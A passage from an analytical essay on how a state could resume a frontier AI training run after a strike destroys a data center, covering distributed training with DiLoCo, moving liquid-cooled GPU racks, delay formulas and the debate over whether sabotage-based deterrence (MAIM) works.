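The method also tolerates ordinary hardware failures, though its best-known figures overstate its advantage. Google DeepMind's announcement compares 88% useful time with 27% for conventional training, but the 27% comes from a simulated system that cannot continue on fewer chips after a failure. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports 58% for a conventional system that can. Both simulations assume 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, about six times the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. At Meta's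 rate, the method's advantage over the better conventional system would be roughly 10 to 16 percentage points.

### What these methods have trained

Among the largest and newest public runs, the one described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) produced the biggest model. *Agora* (2026) describes another, Pluralis-8B, which was trained by dividing its layers among computers on the internet instead of using DiLoCo.

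| Run | Parameters | Where it trained | Steps between exchanges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 100 | 7 minutes of communication after every 38 of training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions, linked at 2–5 gigabits per second | 24 for each piece | Over 20 times faster than conventional training on the same links |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Groups of at least 8 B200s on the internet | 30 | 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |
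| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines on the internet | Continuous exchange | 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster |

The speed comparison for the 12-billion-parameter model is weak because the conventional run had only the minimum bandwidth available. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The result still shows that DiLoCo can work over links that a state could plausibly find without new construction.

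The best evidence on compression comes from the training of Covenant-72B, in which each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 parameter changes, using about 14 bits for each one's value and position, and saved the rest for later rounds. For a 1-trillion-parameter model, the same scheme would reduce each site's update to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 22 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would learn well with this much compression. Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

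The loss of quality seems modest. In Google DeepMind's tests, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for conventional training. At 9 billion parameters, it scored slightly higher on text and about one point lower on images. Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama 2 70B on several other tests, but the two models had different training data, so comparing their scores is weak evidence about the training method.

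A less favorable estimate comes from research cited by Epoch AI, in which splitting training across eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Similar benchmark scores are consistent with this, because a model can lose a third of its training computation and score only slightly lower. If the penalty grows smoothly with the number of sites, two sites would need about 14% more computation than one, and four would need about 31% more. Joining two large clusters is therefore better than joining eight small ones.

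### When a second site is worth adding

In the earlier example, a 100-day run was 80% complete. One replacement site half as fast as the old cluster would need 40 days to finish it. Two such sites with a 14% penalty would need about 23 days, ignoring pauses. The second site saves 17 days, but only if it is ready at once. If the run was only 20% complete, the second site saves 68 days, which leaves much more time to prepare it.

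The developer can start on one site and add the other when it is ready. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated this with a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips. Adding four more groups for half of the computation cut the training time by 25%, the most that the extra chips could have saved. Conventional training got no faster, because it spent time transferring the model and exchanging gradients. A new site can copy the model from a working site while the others keep training.

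DiLoCo still requires each site to be able to train a complete copy of the model by itself, so it doesn't solve the network problems of inference sites described in the previous section. However, different sites can use different generations of chip. Google DeepMind trained on two generations of TPU together without a clear loss of quality.

The larger problem is changing the method partway through an important run. Lidin and colleagues had to alter their training schedule when fewer computers joined than expected, and later reduced the size of the outer updates because progress had slowed. A frontier developer that had never used DiLoCo would have to find such settings while training a model it cannot risk damaging. It should run a smaller rehearsal in peacetime and save the settings with the checkpoint. Without that preparation, it would do better to resume conventional training on the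 best single cluster and test DiLoCo on a copy of the model.

### Work for scattered chips

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites. One strong cluster can update the model while other sites generate rollouts and send them back. The rollouts are mostly text, so they need little bandwidth.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. More than 800 machines contributed to the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model, and in December 2025 Epoch AI described it as the largest distributed run of its kind. Rollouts used 80% of the computing, and updates used the rest. Generating text is slow because the chip spends much of its time reading the model from memory. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups of rollouts that all scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from them.

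If the same split applied to a lost site of 1.1 million H100e, the state would need a single cluster of about 220,000 for the updates. The other 880,000, about the capacity of OpenAI's whole inference fleet at the end of 2025, could be scattered. Epoch AI estimates that at least eight US sites besides Colossus 2 had 220,000 H100e or more by June 2026, so an interrupted reinforcement-learning run would be much easier to replace than pre-training. However, the 80% figure comes from one fairly small model, and other runs may have a very different split. Prime Intellect trained that model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so there is little newer evidence on how well the distributed version scales.

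A state could assign the hardware it takes over like this:

| Hardware | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster with suitable chips | Pre-training, or the updates in reinforcement learning | Size |
| Second training cluster with dedicated fibre | Synchronous training with the first | Link speed and rehearsal |
| Second training cluster without dedicated fibre | A separate DiLoCo site | Untested settings and some lost efficiency |
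| Inference sites | Rollouts and synthetic data | Time to receive each new model |
| Smaller or older clusters | Evaluations and small experiments | Memory and staff time |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for later training. Generating it, like running evaluations, involves many separate jobs that sites can finish in any order. Small experiments, such as testing a learning rate on a small model, each fit on a modest cluster. Moving this work to other sites frees the strongest cluster for the main run, but it speeds up that run only if the strongest cluster would otherwise have done the work.

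Rollout sites also have to receive the new model quickly. A 1-trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it takes under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than four hours at one gigabit per second. Each site needs to receive only one copy from outside, which its servers can then share.

Meanwhile, the main cluster keeps updating the model. Developers often accept rollouts from a version two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI. If the cluster updates the model every ten minutes, the 27-minute transfer and 20 minutes of generation would make the rollouts almost five updates old when they return. Rollouts from a two-hour AI agent task would be about 12 updates old even without the transfer. The developer could reserve long tasks for the best-connected sites, compress the model, or slow the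 updates, which would waste some of the main cluster's capacity.

The state also needs to check the rollouts it receives, because a faulty or sabotaged site could return bad ones. Covenant-72B had a similar problem because it accepted training updates from strangers. Its software tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model on small batches of data, and scaled every accepted update so that no single contributor could dominate. A state could use similar checks on a DiLoCo site run by people it doesn't know. For rollouts, it could rerun a sample on trusted machines and score the answers again.

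Inference sites still could not take over pre-training. If the attack came late in pre-training, the developer could end that stage early and move on to reinforcement learning, where the scattered chips are useful. It would probably want a short final phase of pre-training on high-quality data first. For Covenant-72B, that phase used about 1.3% of the tokens (14.2 billion of 1.1 trillion), so one modest training cluster might manage it. The finished model would probably be weaker than planned, but the state might have it weeks or months sooner.

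## Moving the hardware to a new site

Most of the accelerators a state takes over should stay where they are. They already have power, cooling and some kind of network, and those that can't join a training cluster can generate rollouts. Moving them makes sense only when their current building is unsuitable, and it works much better for thousands of chips than for hundreds of thousands. Trucking the hardware is cheap, but building a hall that can power and cool it can take years.

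### When to consider a move

Small lots in unsuitable buildings are the best candidates for a move. Moving them gives them a proper network, although the state still has to deal with every owner. A boxed server with eight Nvidia B200s weighs 155 kilograms, according to the retailer Wiredzone, so a small crew with a lift can handle it. Filling the 8,192-accelerator network described earlier takes 1,024 of these servers. Together they weigh about 159 tonnes, fit on roughly ten trucks and need about 15 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center could supply. The state would get a cluster of about 20,000 H100e for reinforcement learning.

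A state might also empty a site that the enemy is likely to hit next, or salvage what remains of the destroyed cluster. In the Gulf strikes, water and the loss of power and cooling seem to have stopped more servers than the blasts did. Moving accelerators out of a wrecked hall interrupts nobody's work, but they may have smoke damage. Lenovo, which sells Nvidia's racks, warns that dust and corrosive gases can make a system fail, and sets a limit on how fast the surrounding air may corrode copper. Technicians would have to clean and inspect salvaged machines before switching them on.

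The ideal destination is a finished hall with power but no chips. Such halls normally fill quickly because their owners have already ordered the chips. They would stay empty if the enemy had also attacked chip factories or cut off shipping, and the state could then fill them with accelerators from weaker sites. The state would gain nothing by moving a working cluster into a hall no better than the one it already occupies.

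### Taking out a rack and reinstalling it

The newest large clusters are harder to move than boxed servers because each rack is a single liquid-cooled machine. According to *Hardware*, a page of Nvidia's manual, a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 compute trays with a total of 72 GPUs, and nine NVLink switch trays. Copper cables at the back connect the trays. Power shelves convert the building's supply to about 50 volts and feed it to the trays along a metal bar. Pipes called manifolds carry coolant to and from the trays.

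Product guides for similar racks from Lenovo and HPE, another server maker, list most of the equipment for a move. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Operators stop the jobs, copy any data worth keeping and erase the drives. They label every cable and switch off the rack at the power panel.
2. Technicians close the valves to the cooling loop, drain the coolant into tanks and fill the pipes with nitrogen, as Lenovo does when it ships a new rack. A rack full of nitrogen tolerates −40°C in transit. Lenovo's limit with water inside is 5°C, so an undrained rack could freeze on a winter road.
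3. They disconnect the power cables, hoses and network fibres and cap every open end.
4. They roll the rack up a ramp into a padded crate.
5. Trucks with air suspension carry the crates to the new site under guard.
6. Movers put each rack on a floor that can bear it. With the dimensions in Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-GB200-NVL72*, a rack weighing 1.36 tonnes puts about 2.1 tonnes on each square metre it covers.
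7. Electricians connect the power. Plumbers flush the building's pipes, connect and fill the rack, let out trapped air and check for leaks.
8. Network technicians reconnect the fibres, and engineers run the same acceptance tests as for a cluster taken over in place.

The crew should probably leave the trays in the rack. Each of the 27 trays has a coolant inlet and outlet, so removing them all means opening and closing 54 couplings per rack. Lenovo assembles and tests its racks at the factory so that customers can install them directly, which suggests that a well-packed rack survives one journey. Much less is documented about a second journey after months of use.

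### Trucks, labour and the value of the load

A GB200 NVL72 GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 1.1 million H100e is 440,000 GPUs, or about 6,100 racks of 72. TechRadar gives the weight of a rack as 1.36 tonnes, for a total of about 8,300 tonnes. HPE's related model, which holds up to 136 GPUs, is heavier, at 1.89 tonnes when full of coolant. Nvidia lists the power draw of the 72-GPU rack as 120 kilowatts, while Supermicro gives a range that goes up to 135. At 130 kilowatts each, the 6,100 racks would draw about 800 megawatts.

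The GPU racks also need supporting equipment. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes a standard unit of 16 GPU racks and 10 management racks. At that ratio, the cluster would need another 3,800 racks, for a total of about 9,900.

A large American truck can carry about 20 tonnes, or 14 bare racks. Assuming ten per truck to allow for crates, the move would take about 1,000 truckloads. The American Transportation Research Institute put the average cost of running a truck at $2.26 a mile in 2024, so sending 1,000 trucks 1,000 miles would cost about $2.3 million. Guards, insurance and careful handling would add to that, but even at ten times the rate, the total would be only about $23 million.

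Labour costs more than the trucks. Contractors for a Sacramento data center charged $200 an hour to move servers in 2022, according to Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally*. If that rate is per worker and each rack takes 40 hours of work across both sites, labour comes to $79 million.

The hardware is worth far more than the move would cost. At TweakTown's price of $3 million per rack, the GPU racks alone cost about $18 billion. Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment, including networks, gives about $24 billion. The table compares the costs of the move with a hardware value of $20 billion.

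| Cost | Assumption | Amount | Share of hardware value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 1,000 loads, 1,000 miles, $22.60 a mile | $23 million | 0.1% |
| Labour | 9,900 racks, 40 hours each, $200 an hour | $79 million | 0.4% |
| Damage | 1% of GPU racks destroyed | $183 million | 0.9% |
| Idle chips | Three weeks at $1.60 per H100e-hour | $887 million | 4.4% |

The figures of 40 hours, 1% and three weeks are illustrative. But idle chips cost about $42 million a day, so two and a half days of delay would cost more than all the trucks and movers. A state should therefore pay for the best crews it can find and leave each rack running until the new hall is ready for it.

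### Finding a hall with enough power and cooling

The new site needs more power than the 800 megawatts the racks use. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20 to 40% for cooling and electrical losses at peak load. The site would therefore need about 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts. That may be slightly high, since Epoch AI estimated 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 at about this size.

The new site needs both liquid and air cooling. HPE's 72-GPU rack gives off 115 kilowatts of heat to liquid and 17 to air, so 6,100 racks need about 700 megawatts of liquid cooling and 100 of air cooling. HPE's standard cooling unit, which transfers heat from the racks' coolant to the building's water, handles 1.3 megawatts, so the hall would need about 540 of them. Lenovo requires 59 litres of coolant a minute for each of its racks if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and three times as much at 45°C. Even at the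 lower flow rate, the pumps for 6,100 racks would have to move six cubic metres a second.

No state could build a new site in time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt. Land, building and utilities cost about $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $11 billion for this cluster, which is roughly a hundred times the cost of trucks and labour.

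The hall must therefore exist already, and a gigawatt hall would be empty only if it had been built for chips that never arrived. A state is more likely to find 50 megawatts at each of several sites. With Epoch AI's overhead figures, 50 megawatts is enough for about 260 racks, or 47,000 H100e.

Cooling can limit a site even after its chips are in place. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw in satellite images of Colossus 1 that workers had removed some of the chillers while adding cooling towers. It lowered its estimate of running capacity from 276,000 H100e to 209,000, then raised it again in early November. Epoch AI inferred the drop from the images, and the site's operator didn't announce that any chips were off.

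### The fastest known installation

Colossus 1 is also the best evidence of how fast a company can install accelerators. In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online there in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Both companies had reasons to advertise their speed, but Epoch AI's satellite images roughly support the 122-day figure. They show construction starting on 24 April, 131 days before the cluster reached 100,000 chips.

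The 19 days between the first rack and the start of training probably don't cover the whole cluster. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July, which would put the first rack in early July. Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 H100s were running on 11 August and that the rest were running by 2 September. If those dates are right, the full installation took about two months.

xAI had much in place before the first rack arrived. The building was a former Electrolux factory, and xAI had obtained its chips in advance, some of them from a shipment meant for Tesla. It used gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and workers were still connecting the second substation in March 2025. A state that wanted to match this speed would need a building, a power source and cooling equipment on the day it decided to move.

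Colossus held 64 H100s per rack, so 100,000 of them filled about 1,560 racks. xAI installed an average of 26 racks a day over two months, and about 53 a day in the last three weeks. At these rates, installing 6,100 racks would take between four and eight months, even in a hall that was ready for them. More crews could work faster, and a shortage of power may have slowed xAI more than a shortage of labour did. Even so, installation would take longer than the three to eight weeks estimated earlier for taking over a cluster in place.

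A smaller move looks much faster. Installing 260 racks at the same rates would take five to ten days. A prepared crew might finish the whole move, including draining, transport and testing, in three to five weeks.

### Sacramento and Cheyenne

Twitter's departure from Sacramento in 2022 is the nearest precedent in size. Techdirt quotes the account in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, who had just bought the company. The data center held about 5,200 Twitter racks of roughly 1.1 tonnes each, or about 5,900 tonnes. A manager told Musk that the company needed six to nine months to move them safely, but he gave her 90 days. The destination rooms in Portland, Oregon, had different rack and power densities, so Twitter would have to upgrade them before the move.

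Musk then went to Sacramento himself, pried open the floor with a pocket knife and unplugged a rack. Twitter disconnected the site on Christmas Eve, according to Woo and Holmes's *Musk's Server Cuts at Twitter Could Inspire Other CEOs*. Asia Business Daily's *Moving? It Takes Long* reports that a cheap moving company removed about 700 racks in three days, starting the day after Christmas. Twitter moved the rest in January, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers at one of X's data centers* (2023).

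At 233 racks a day, a crew could remove all 6,100 racks in the example in 26 days. But the racks moved at that rate held ordinary servers with no coolant to drain, and the movers rolled them out without crates and tied them down with store-bought straps. Nobody had wiped the users' data, so the team padlocked the trucks. The figures also cover only the removal, not the time until the machines worked again in Portland.

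Twitter's service was unstable for about two months afterwards. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake and said that nobody had told him about 70,000 references to Sacramento written into the company's software. That suggests the move failed mainly because the remaining software still depended on the old site, although some machines may also have been damaged. A training run has no public users, but its scripts can also contain the addresses of particular servers and disks. Engineers should find these addresses before moving the hardware.

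Cheyenne, a weather and climate supercomputer in Wyoming, is a closer match for the plumbing. The US government auctioned it in 2024 for about $480,000. It weighed 47 tons, and the buyer had to hire professional movers, according to Cowboy State Daily's *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000* (2024). Cheyenne weighed about as much as 31 GB200 racks, or half a percent of the load in the example. Tom's Hardware's *For sale* lists 28 water-cooled racks with 8,064 processors and quotes auction notes that mention water spraying from faulty quick disconnects, the couplings on the coolant hoses.

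For comparison, Data Center Dynamics cites a pre-construction price of $25 million to $35 million for Cheyenne's predecessor. The sale price mostly reflects Cheyenne's age after seven years of operation. According to heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars*, Cheyenne would probably never run again. The sale is therefore evidence that a buyer can remove such a machine, but not that anyone can get it running again elsewhere.

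### Leaks, mismatched parts and lost support

TweakTown also reported leaks from the hoses, connectors and branch pipes of early GB200 racks. The makers found the leaks before mass production and had time to fix them, so the racks now in use should leak less. But a move puts stress on every joint, and coolant that drips onto a live tray can destroy four GPUs. Crews should hold each rack's coolant loop under pressure and check for leaks before they switch the rack on.

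Parts that don't fit are a more likely cause of delay. HPE sells separate power cables for 400-volt and 480-volt supplies, for North America and other regions, and for connection from above or below. Lenovo's manifolds come in top-feed and bottom-feed versions, and a rack with its pipes at the bottom can't connect directly to overhead pipes. The old network fibres may also be too short for the new layout. None of these parts is unusual, but ordering 6,100 sets could take weeks. The state should send someone to measure the destination before anyone unplugs a rack.

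A move may also void the warranty if the maker blames damage on untrained movers. The state can promise to pay for repairs, but it still needs the maker's technicians and spare parts. Lenovo advises customers to keep spares on site for at least 2% of their trays, and offers next-day repair only if they have them. For 6,100 racks, that is about 2,200 spare compute trays. Hiring the makers to supervise the move would be a cheap way to keep their support.

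### Diverting chips before anyone installs them

A state avoids most of these problems if it redirects accelerators that are still in their crates. Musk did this in late 2023. Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X and xAI* quotes an internal Nvidia memo, first reported by CNBC, about 12,000 H100s that Nvidia had set aside for Tesla. Nvidia redirected them to X, formerly Twitter. In exchange, Tesla was to get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. The swap delayed Tesla's chips, worth more than $500 million, by months.

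Musk replied that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on", according to Data Center Dynamics. They would have sat in a warehouse until Tesla finished an extension to its Texas factory. If he was right, the swap did Tesla little harm and gave X working chips months sooner. It is also another example of chips being of no use until a data hall is ready for them.

The same approach could supply a large share of a replacement cluster, since the chips sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 totaled more than three times the example's 1.1 million H100e. New racks come with the maker's packaging, warranty and test results, and redirecting them delays the buyer but doesn't interrupt a running service. The law is also simpler. Nvidia and the server makers sell these products, so the government could use a priority order to put the interrupted training run first.

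The state would still have to match the racks to a data hall, because manufacturers build them for a particular customer's power and cooling systems. The easiest solution is to let the racks be delivered to the site they were built for and take over that site when it opens.

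## How much delay a strike still causes

If an enemy destroyed a training cluster and the state took over a similar one, the interrupted run would probably finish about six to eleven weeks late. A developer that had prepared for this might lose less than four weeks, and one that waited for a new cluster would lose at least four months. These figures come from a short formula, and some of the durations in it are guesses.

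### A formula for the delay

Let

- *s* be the days between the strike and the restart of training, including the legal order, the handover and testing,
- *L* be the days of work lost since the last surviving checkpoint,
- *R* be the days of training that were left on the old cluster, and
- *r* be the new cluster's speed divided by the old one's.

The run then finishes late by

*s* + *L* + (*R* + *L*)(1/*r* − 1)

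days. The last term is the extra time at lower speed. It includes *L* because the new cluster has to repeat the lost work at its own pace.

Suppose a strike comes with 40 days of a run remaining, one day of work is lost, the takeover takes 21 days and the new cluster runs at 70% of the old speed. The remaining 41 days of work then take 41 / 0.7, or about 59 days, so the run ends about 80 days after the strike instead of 40, a delay of about 40 days. The 70% is realistic for the largest American sites. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta each have about 770,000 H100e, which is 70% of the 1.1 million that Colossus 2 had in August 2026.

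With 80 days left in the run, the same takeover would delay it by 57 days, mostly because the replacement cluster is slower. With ten days left, the delay would be 27 days, nearly all of it from the handover. A developer hit near the end of a run should therefore take the first adequate cluster it can get, while one hit near the beginning can wait another week or two for a faster one.

A large enough replacement could in theory remove the delay. In the example, it would have to run 2.2 times as fast as the old cluster, which would take about 2.4 million H100e at the same efficiency. Three or four of the largest surviving sites together have that much. However, the run might not be able to use that many chips well, because the amount of data it processes per step is part of the training recipe.

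### Other replacements

The table keeps the 40 remaining days and the one lost day, and changes only the replacement.

| Replacement | Days until training resumes | Speed against the old cluster | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One similar cluster, prepared and rehearsed | 7 | 70% | 26 |
| One similar cluster, unprepared | 21–56 | 70% | 40–75 |
| Two joined sites, each half as fast | 35–70 | 88% | 42–77 |
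| Four joined sites, each a quarter as fast | 35–70 | 76% | 49–84 |
| One cluster with another maker's chips | 90–180 | 70% | 109–199 |
| 6,100 racks moved to an empty hall | 120–240 | 100% | 121–241 |
| A new cluster | 122–487 | 100% | 123–488 |

Nobody has measured most of the waiting times. The 21 to 56 days for an unprepared takeover come from the Colossus 1 handover and estimates for each step. The two weeks added for connecting joined sites and testing the DiLoCo settings are a guess. The speeds for joined sites include the efficiency penalty for splitting a run but not the pauses. The 90 to 180 days for another maker's chips is one reading of "several months". The range for a new cluster runs from the 122 days Colossus took to 16 months, which Berg and Ho say would normally be very impressive for a similar project. Replacing 1.1 million H100e from scratch would probably take longer,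 because Colossus had only 100,000 GPUs after those 122 days.

The developer can finish sooner than the table suggests by starting on one half-speed site after 21 days and adding the second after 35. It would then finish 34 days late, compared with 63 if it used only the first site.

A strike might delay a reinforcement-learning run very little. If the developer already controls a cluster large enough for the updates and an inference fleet large enough for the rollouts, and needs a week to switch them over, the run could finish about eight days late.

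Losing the checkpoints delays the run more than any problem with the takeover itself. If the enemy destroyed every copy 60 days into this 100-day run, and training restarted at 70% speed after a 21-day takeover, the run would finish 124 days late. A court order halting the takeover would cause less delay. If a judge issued one three weeks after training resumed, and the developer moved to an equal cluster with a fresh checkpoint, the second handover would add 21 days.

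Chinese officials could take over a cluster with less legal resistance, but they would still have to get the software running. Suppose Huawei's Horinger site were destroyed and the state moved its training run to Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which has about 1.6 times the capacity. If the software work took three to six months, the run would finish about 76 to 166 days late, even on the faster cluster.

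### Who bears the rest of the loss

The formula measures the delay to one project and leaves out the delay to the users whose cluster that project takes over. In the 40-day example, the previous users of Fairwater Atlanta would be without it for about 80 days, or longer if the cluster needed work before they could return.

The takeover adds to the national loss, because a cluster does no useful work while engineers clear and test it. Leaving 770,000 H100e idle for 21 days wastes about 16 million H100e-days, worth about $620 million at the $1.60 per H100e-hour used earlier. The loss would be lower if the old users kept some machines until testing began.

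Redirection therefore largely defeats an attack meant to stop one particular model, because the defender recovers most of the lost time. It doesn't stop an attack from slowing the country's AI industry as a whole, since the defender only chooses which companies slow down.

### A model of strikes on a whole country

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates the effects of far larger attacks. The smallest data center strike it covers destroys half of a nation's AI computing, while Colossus 2 was roughly 4 to 8% of what the five US hyperscalers had bought. The model is too coarse to show a 40-day delay to one training run, but it does include the case where a state redirects nearly all its surviving AI computing.

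The calculation has four steps:

1. It sets a target in effective compute, which is the amount of arithmetic multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the arithmetic needed for the same result, every chip counts twice. The targets correspond to two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and superintelligence.
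2. It projects how much computing the United States and China will have, from a forecast of world chip growth and Epoch AI's data on clusters. China starts with about 14% of the world total. The model cuts this to 9% by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote rental.
3. It estimates software progress, which speeds up when researchers have more computing for experiments and for AI assistants. Destroying chips therefore slows the algorithms as well as the training.
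4. It removes the destroyed capacity and compares the date at which the country reaches the target with the date it would have reached it otherwise.

The results differ a great deal between kinds of attack.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50–90% of national computing, once | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the old |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The leading chip and packaging factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect once powerful models exist |
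| Medium | Both | Similar peak, but the strike stays useful for longer |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new computing every month | Much longer delay |

In the model, a strike causes a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. An early attack on chip factories works best because most of the chips that will matter haven't been made yet. But at that stage the attacker has the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

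The model then assumes that the state responds in the month of the attack by giving the leading AI company 90% of all surviving computing, along with 90% of everything built afterwards. The company uses all of it for research and training and stops serving customers, who had taken up 37% of its frontier computing. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company can end up with more computing than it would have had in peacetime. The model's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into nationalising the industry.

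### Why pooling offsets so much

The leading company holds only a modest share of the country's chips, so consolidating them could give it many more. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that consolidation would multiply the computing power of the largest US project by four to five. They expected this alone to bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The figure appears in a note that doesn't show the calculation. Epoch AI's later data suggest a somewhat larger multiple. If the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, they had about 11.4 million, or 6.5 times what OpenAI was using. Some of those chips are abroad, so the multiple on US soil would be lower.

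The two sources' figures can be combined to estimate how much damage pooling can absorb. If the largest project has 1/4.5 of the nation's computing and spends 63% of that on research and training, this work uses 14% of the national total. After a strike destroys a share *d* of the country's AI chips, the state gives the project 0.9 × (1 − *d*) of the original total. This exceeds 14% unless *d* is above about 84%, so an attacker would have to destroy more than five-sixths of the chips to leave the project with less research computing than before the strike.

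That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the state could use 90% of the surviving computing. If it could redirect only half, and mixed chips and weak networks cut the useful speed of that half to 70%, the threshold would fall from 84% to 60%. A strike that destroyed 90% of the chips would then leave the leading project with a quarter of its former research computing instead of almost two-thirds.

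### How far the assumptions hold

Most of the likely errors in the model point the same way.

| Assumption in the model | What is more likely | Estimated delay is |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection happens in the month of the attack | Three to eight weeks for one unprepared cluster, longer for a whole fleet | Too short |
| 90% of surviving computing reaches one company | Many small lots and essential users stay out | Too short |
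| Redirected chips are fully usable | Mixed chips and poor networks waste some of them | Too short, mostly for pre-training |
| Owners and tenants cannot stop it | Injunctions interrupt some orders | Too short for the US, little change for China |
| Construction continues on schedule | Investors and insurers pull back | Too short |
| The strike destroys only computing | It may also kill staff or destroy checkpoints | Too short |
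| The state pools only computing | It could also pool researchers and unpublished methods | Too long |

The handover time matters least. If a strike would otherwise set a country back by three years, the two or three months needed to redirect its clusters are short by comparison. Mixed chips are also less of a problem here than for a single pre-training run, because much of the redirected computing would go to small experiments and AI assistants, which can run on separate clusters.

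The 90% share is harder to justify, at least for the United States. The government can use a priority order to obtain one or two clusters for a hundred days. Taking 90% of everyone's computing for years would require its allocation power, which isn't supposed to make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law. China already has most of the legal power it would need, but it has fewer chips to pool and more types of them.

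Pooling chips would also make it harder to keep building data centers. AI companies pay for new data centers partly with money from customers. A company that stopped serving customers would lose that income just as investors began to fear that new data centers would be attacked too. The government could pay instead. Berg and Ho calculate that an AI project given the same share of the US economy as the Apollo programme would have about $244 billion a year. But a state that had just suffered a major attack would have other uses for the money. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan would make it less likely that Nvidia could supply all the hardware. They also say that very large training runs need smaller test runs first, which take time however many chips are available.

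Pooling existing accelerators probably offsets much of the delay from a large strike, but "nearly cancels" is too strong for the United States unless Congress has acted in advance. The conclusion that a single round of strikes cannot permanently stop AI development is safer, because it assumes only that the defender keeps building.

### Whether a delay is enough

Before anyone tried to calculate how long sabotage would delay a project, critics of MAIM had argued that delay was its main effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a developer can go back to its last good checkpoint, and that an attacker struggles to reach hardware that differs in make and belongs to many organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the war games the essay describes,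 the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI admits that this is weak evidence because the sample is small.

A threat of delay may not deter a government that thinks it is racing for permanent dominance. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because the project ends either way. Redirection strengthens this objection, because a state that races and is attacked may now lose only a few months, while one that gives in still loses the whole project.

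According to the strike model's account, strikes would also push governments towards nationalisation, since the same fear drives both. The extra time would be less useful too, because a country that has just been bombed is likely to move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and build the weapons it thinks it needs, leaving little room for safety research.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They want it to delay the most dangerous development for some years, until states can check what their rivals are doing. A rival that races anyway must spend money protecting its project, even if nobody attacks it. If it also refuses inspection and negotiation, other states learn that it is hostile and can prepare "sober next steps". They also argue that states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. *On the rationality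 of deterring ASI* explains that the original proposal's chip controls were mainly meant to keep chips from rogue states and terrorists, so the case for MAIM doesn't depend on keeping them from a great power.

Their reply works for long delays, but a 40-day delay may not achieve much. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, counts sabotage as effective only if it slows US development by at least six months. Destroying one cluster would cause a much shorter delay if the state took over another. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60% that it would then sabotage US projects, and 60% that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. A working redirection plan should lower the last two probabilities, because China would gain less from a strike and the United States would have less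 reason to give in.

How much a delay matters also depends on how close the race is. Hendrycks and Khoja, answering critics such as Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say he and Delaney noted that the United States and China were probably only months apart. If the leader were three months ahead, a 40-day delay would remove almost half of its lead, unless the follower suffered a similar strike in return.

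If AI progress were very fast, even a few days' delay would matter. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed treaty under which the United States and China would pause software progress but keep building chips. If, as the treaty's proposers estimate, ten times the computing makes AI-driven AI research about five times faster, a hundredfold increase in computing by 2033 would compress a year of progress into about two weeks. At that pace, the defender could lose the race during a three-week handover. But the attacker would have to notice the danger and strike within days, and the defender could copy its model elsewhere first.

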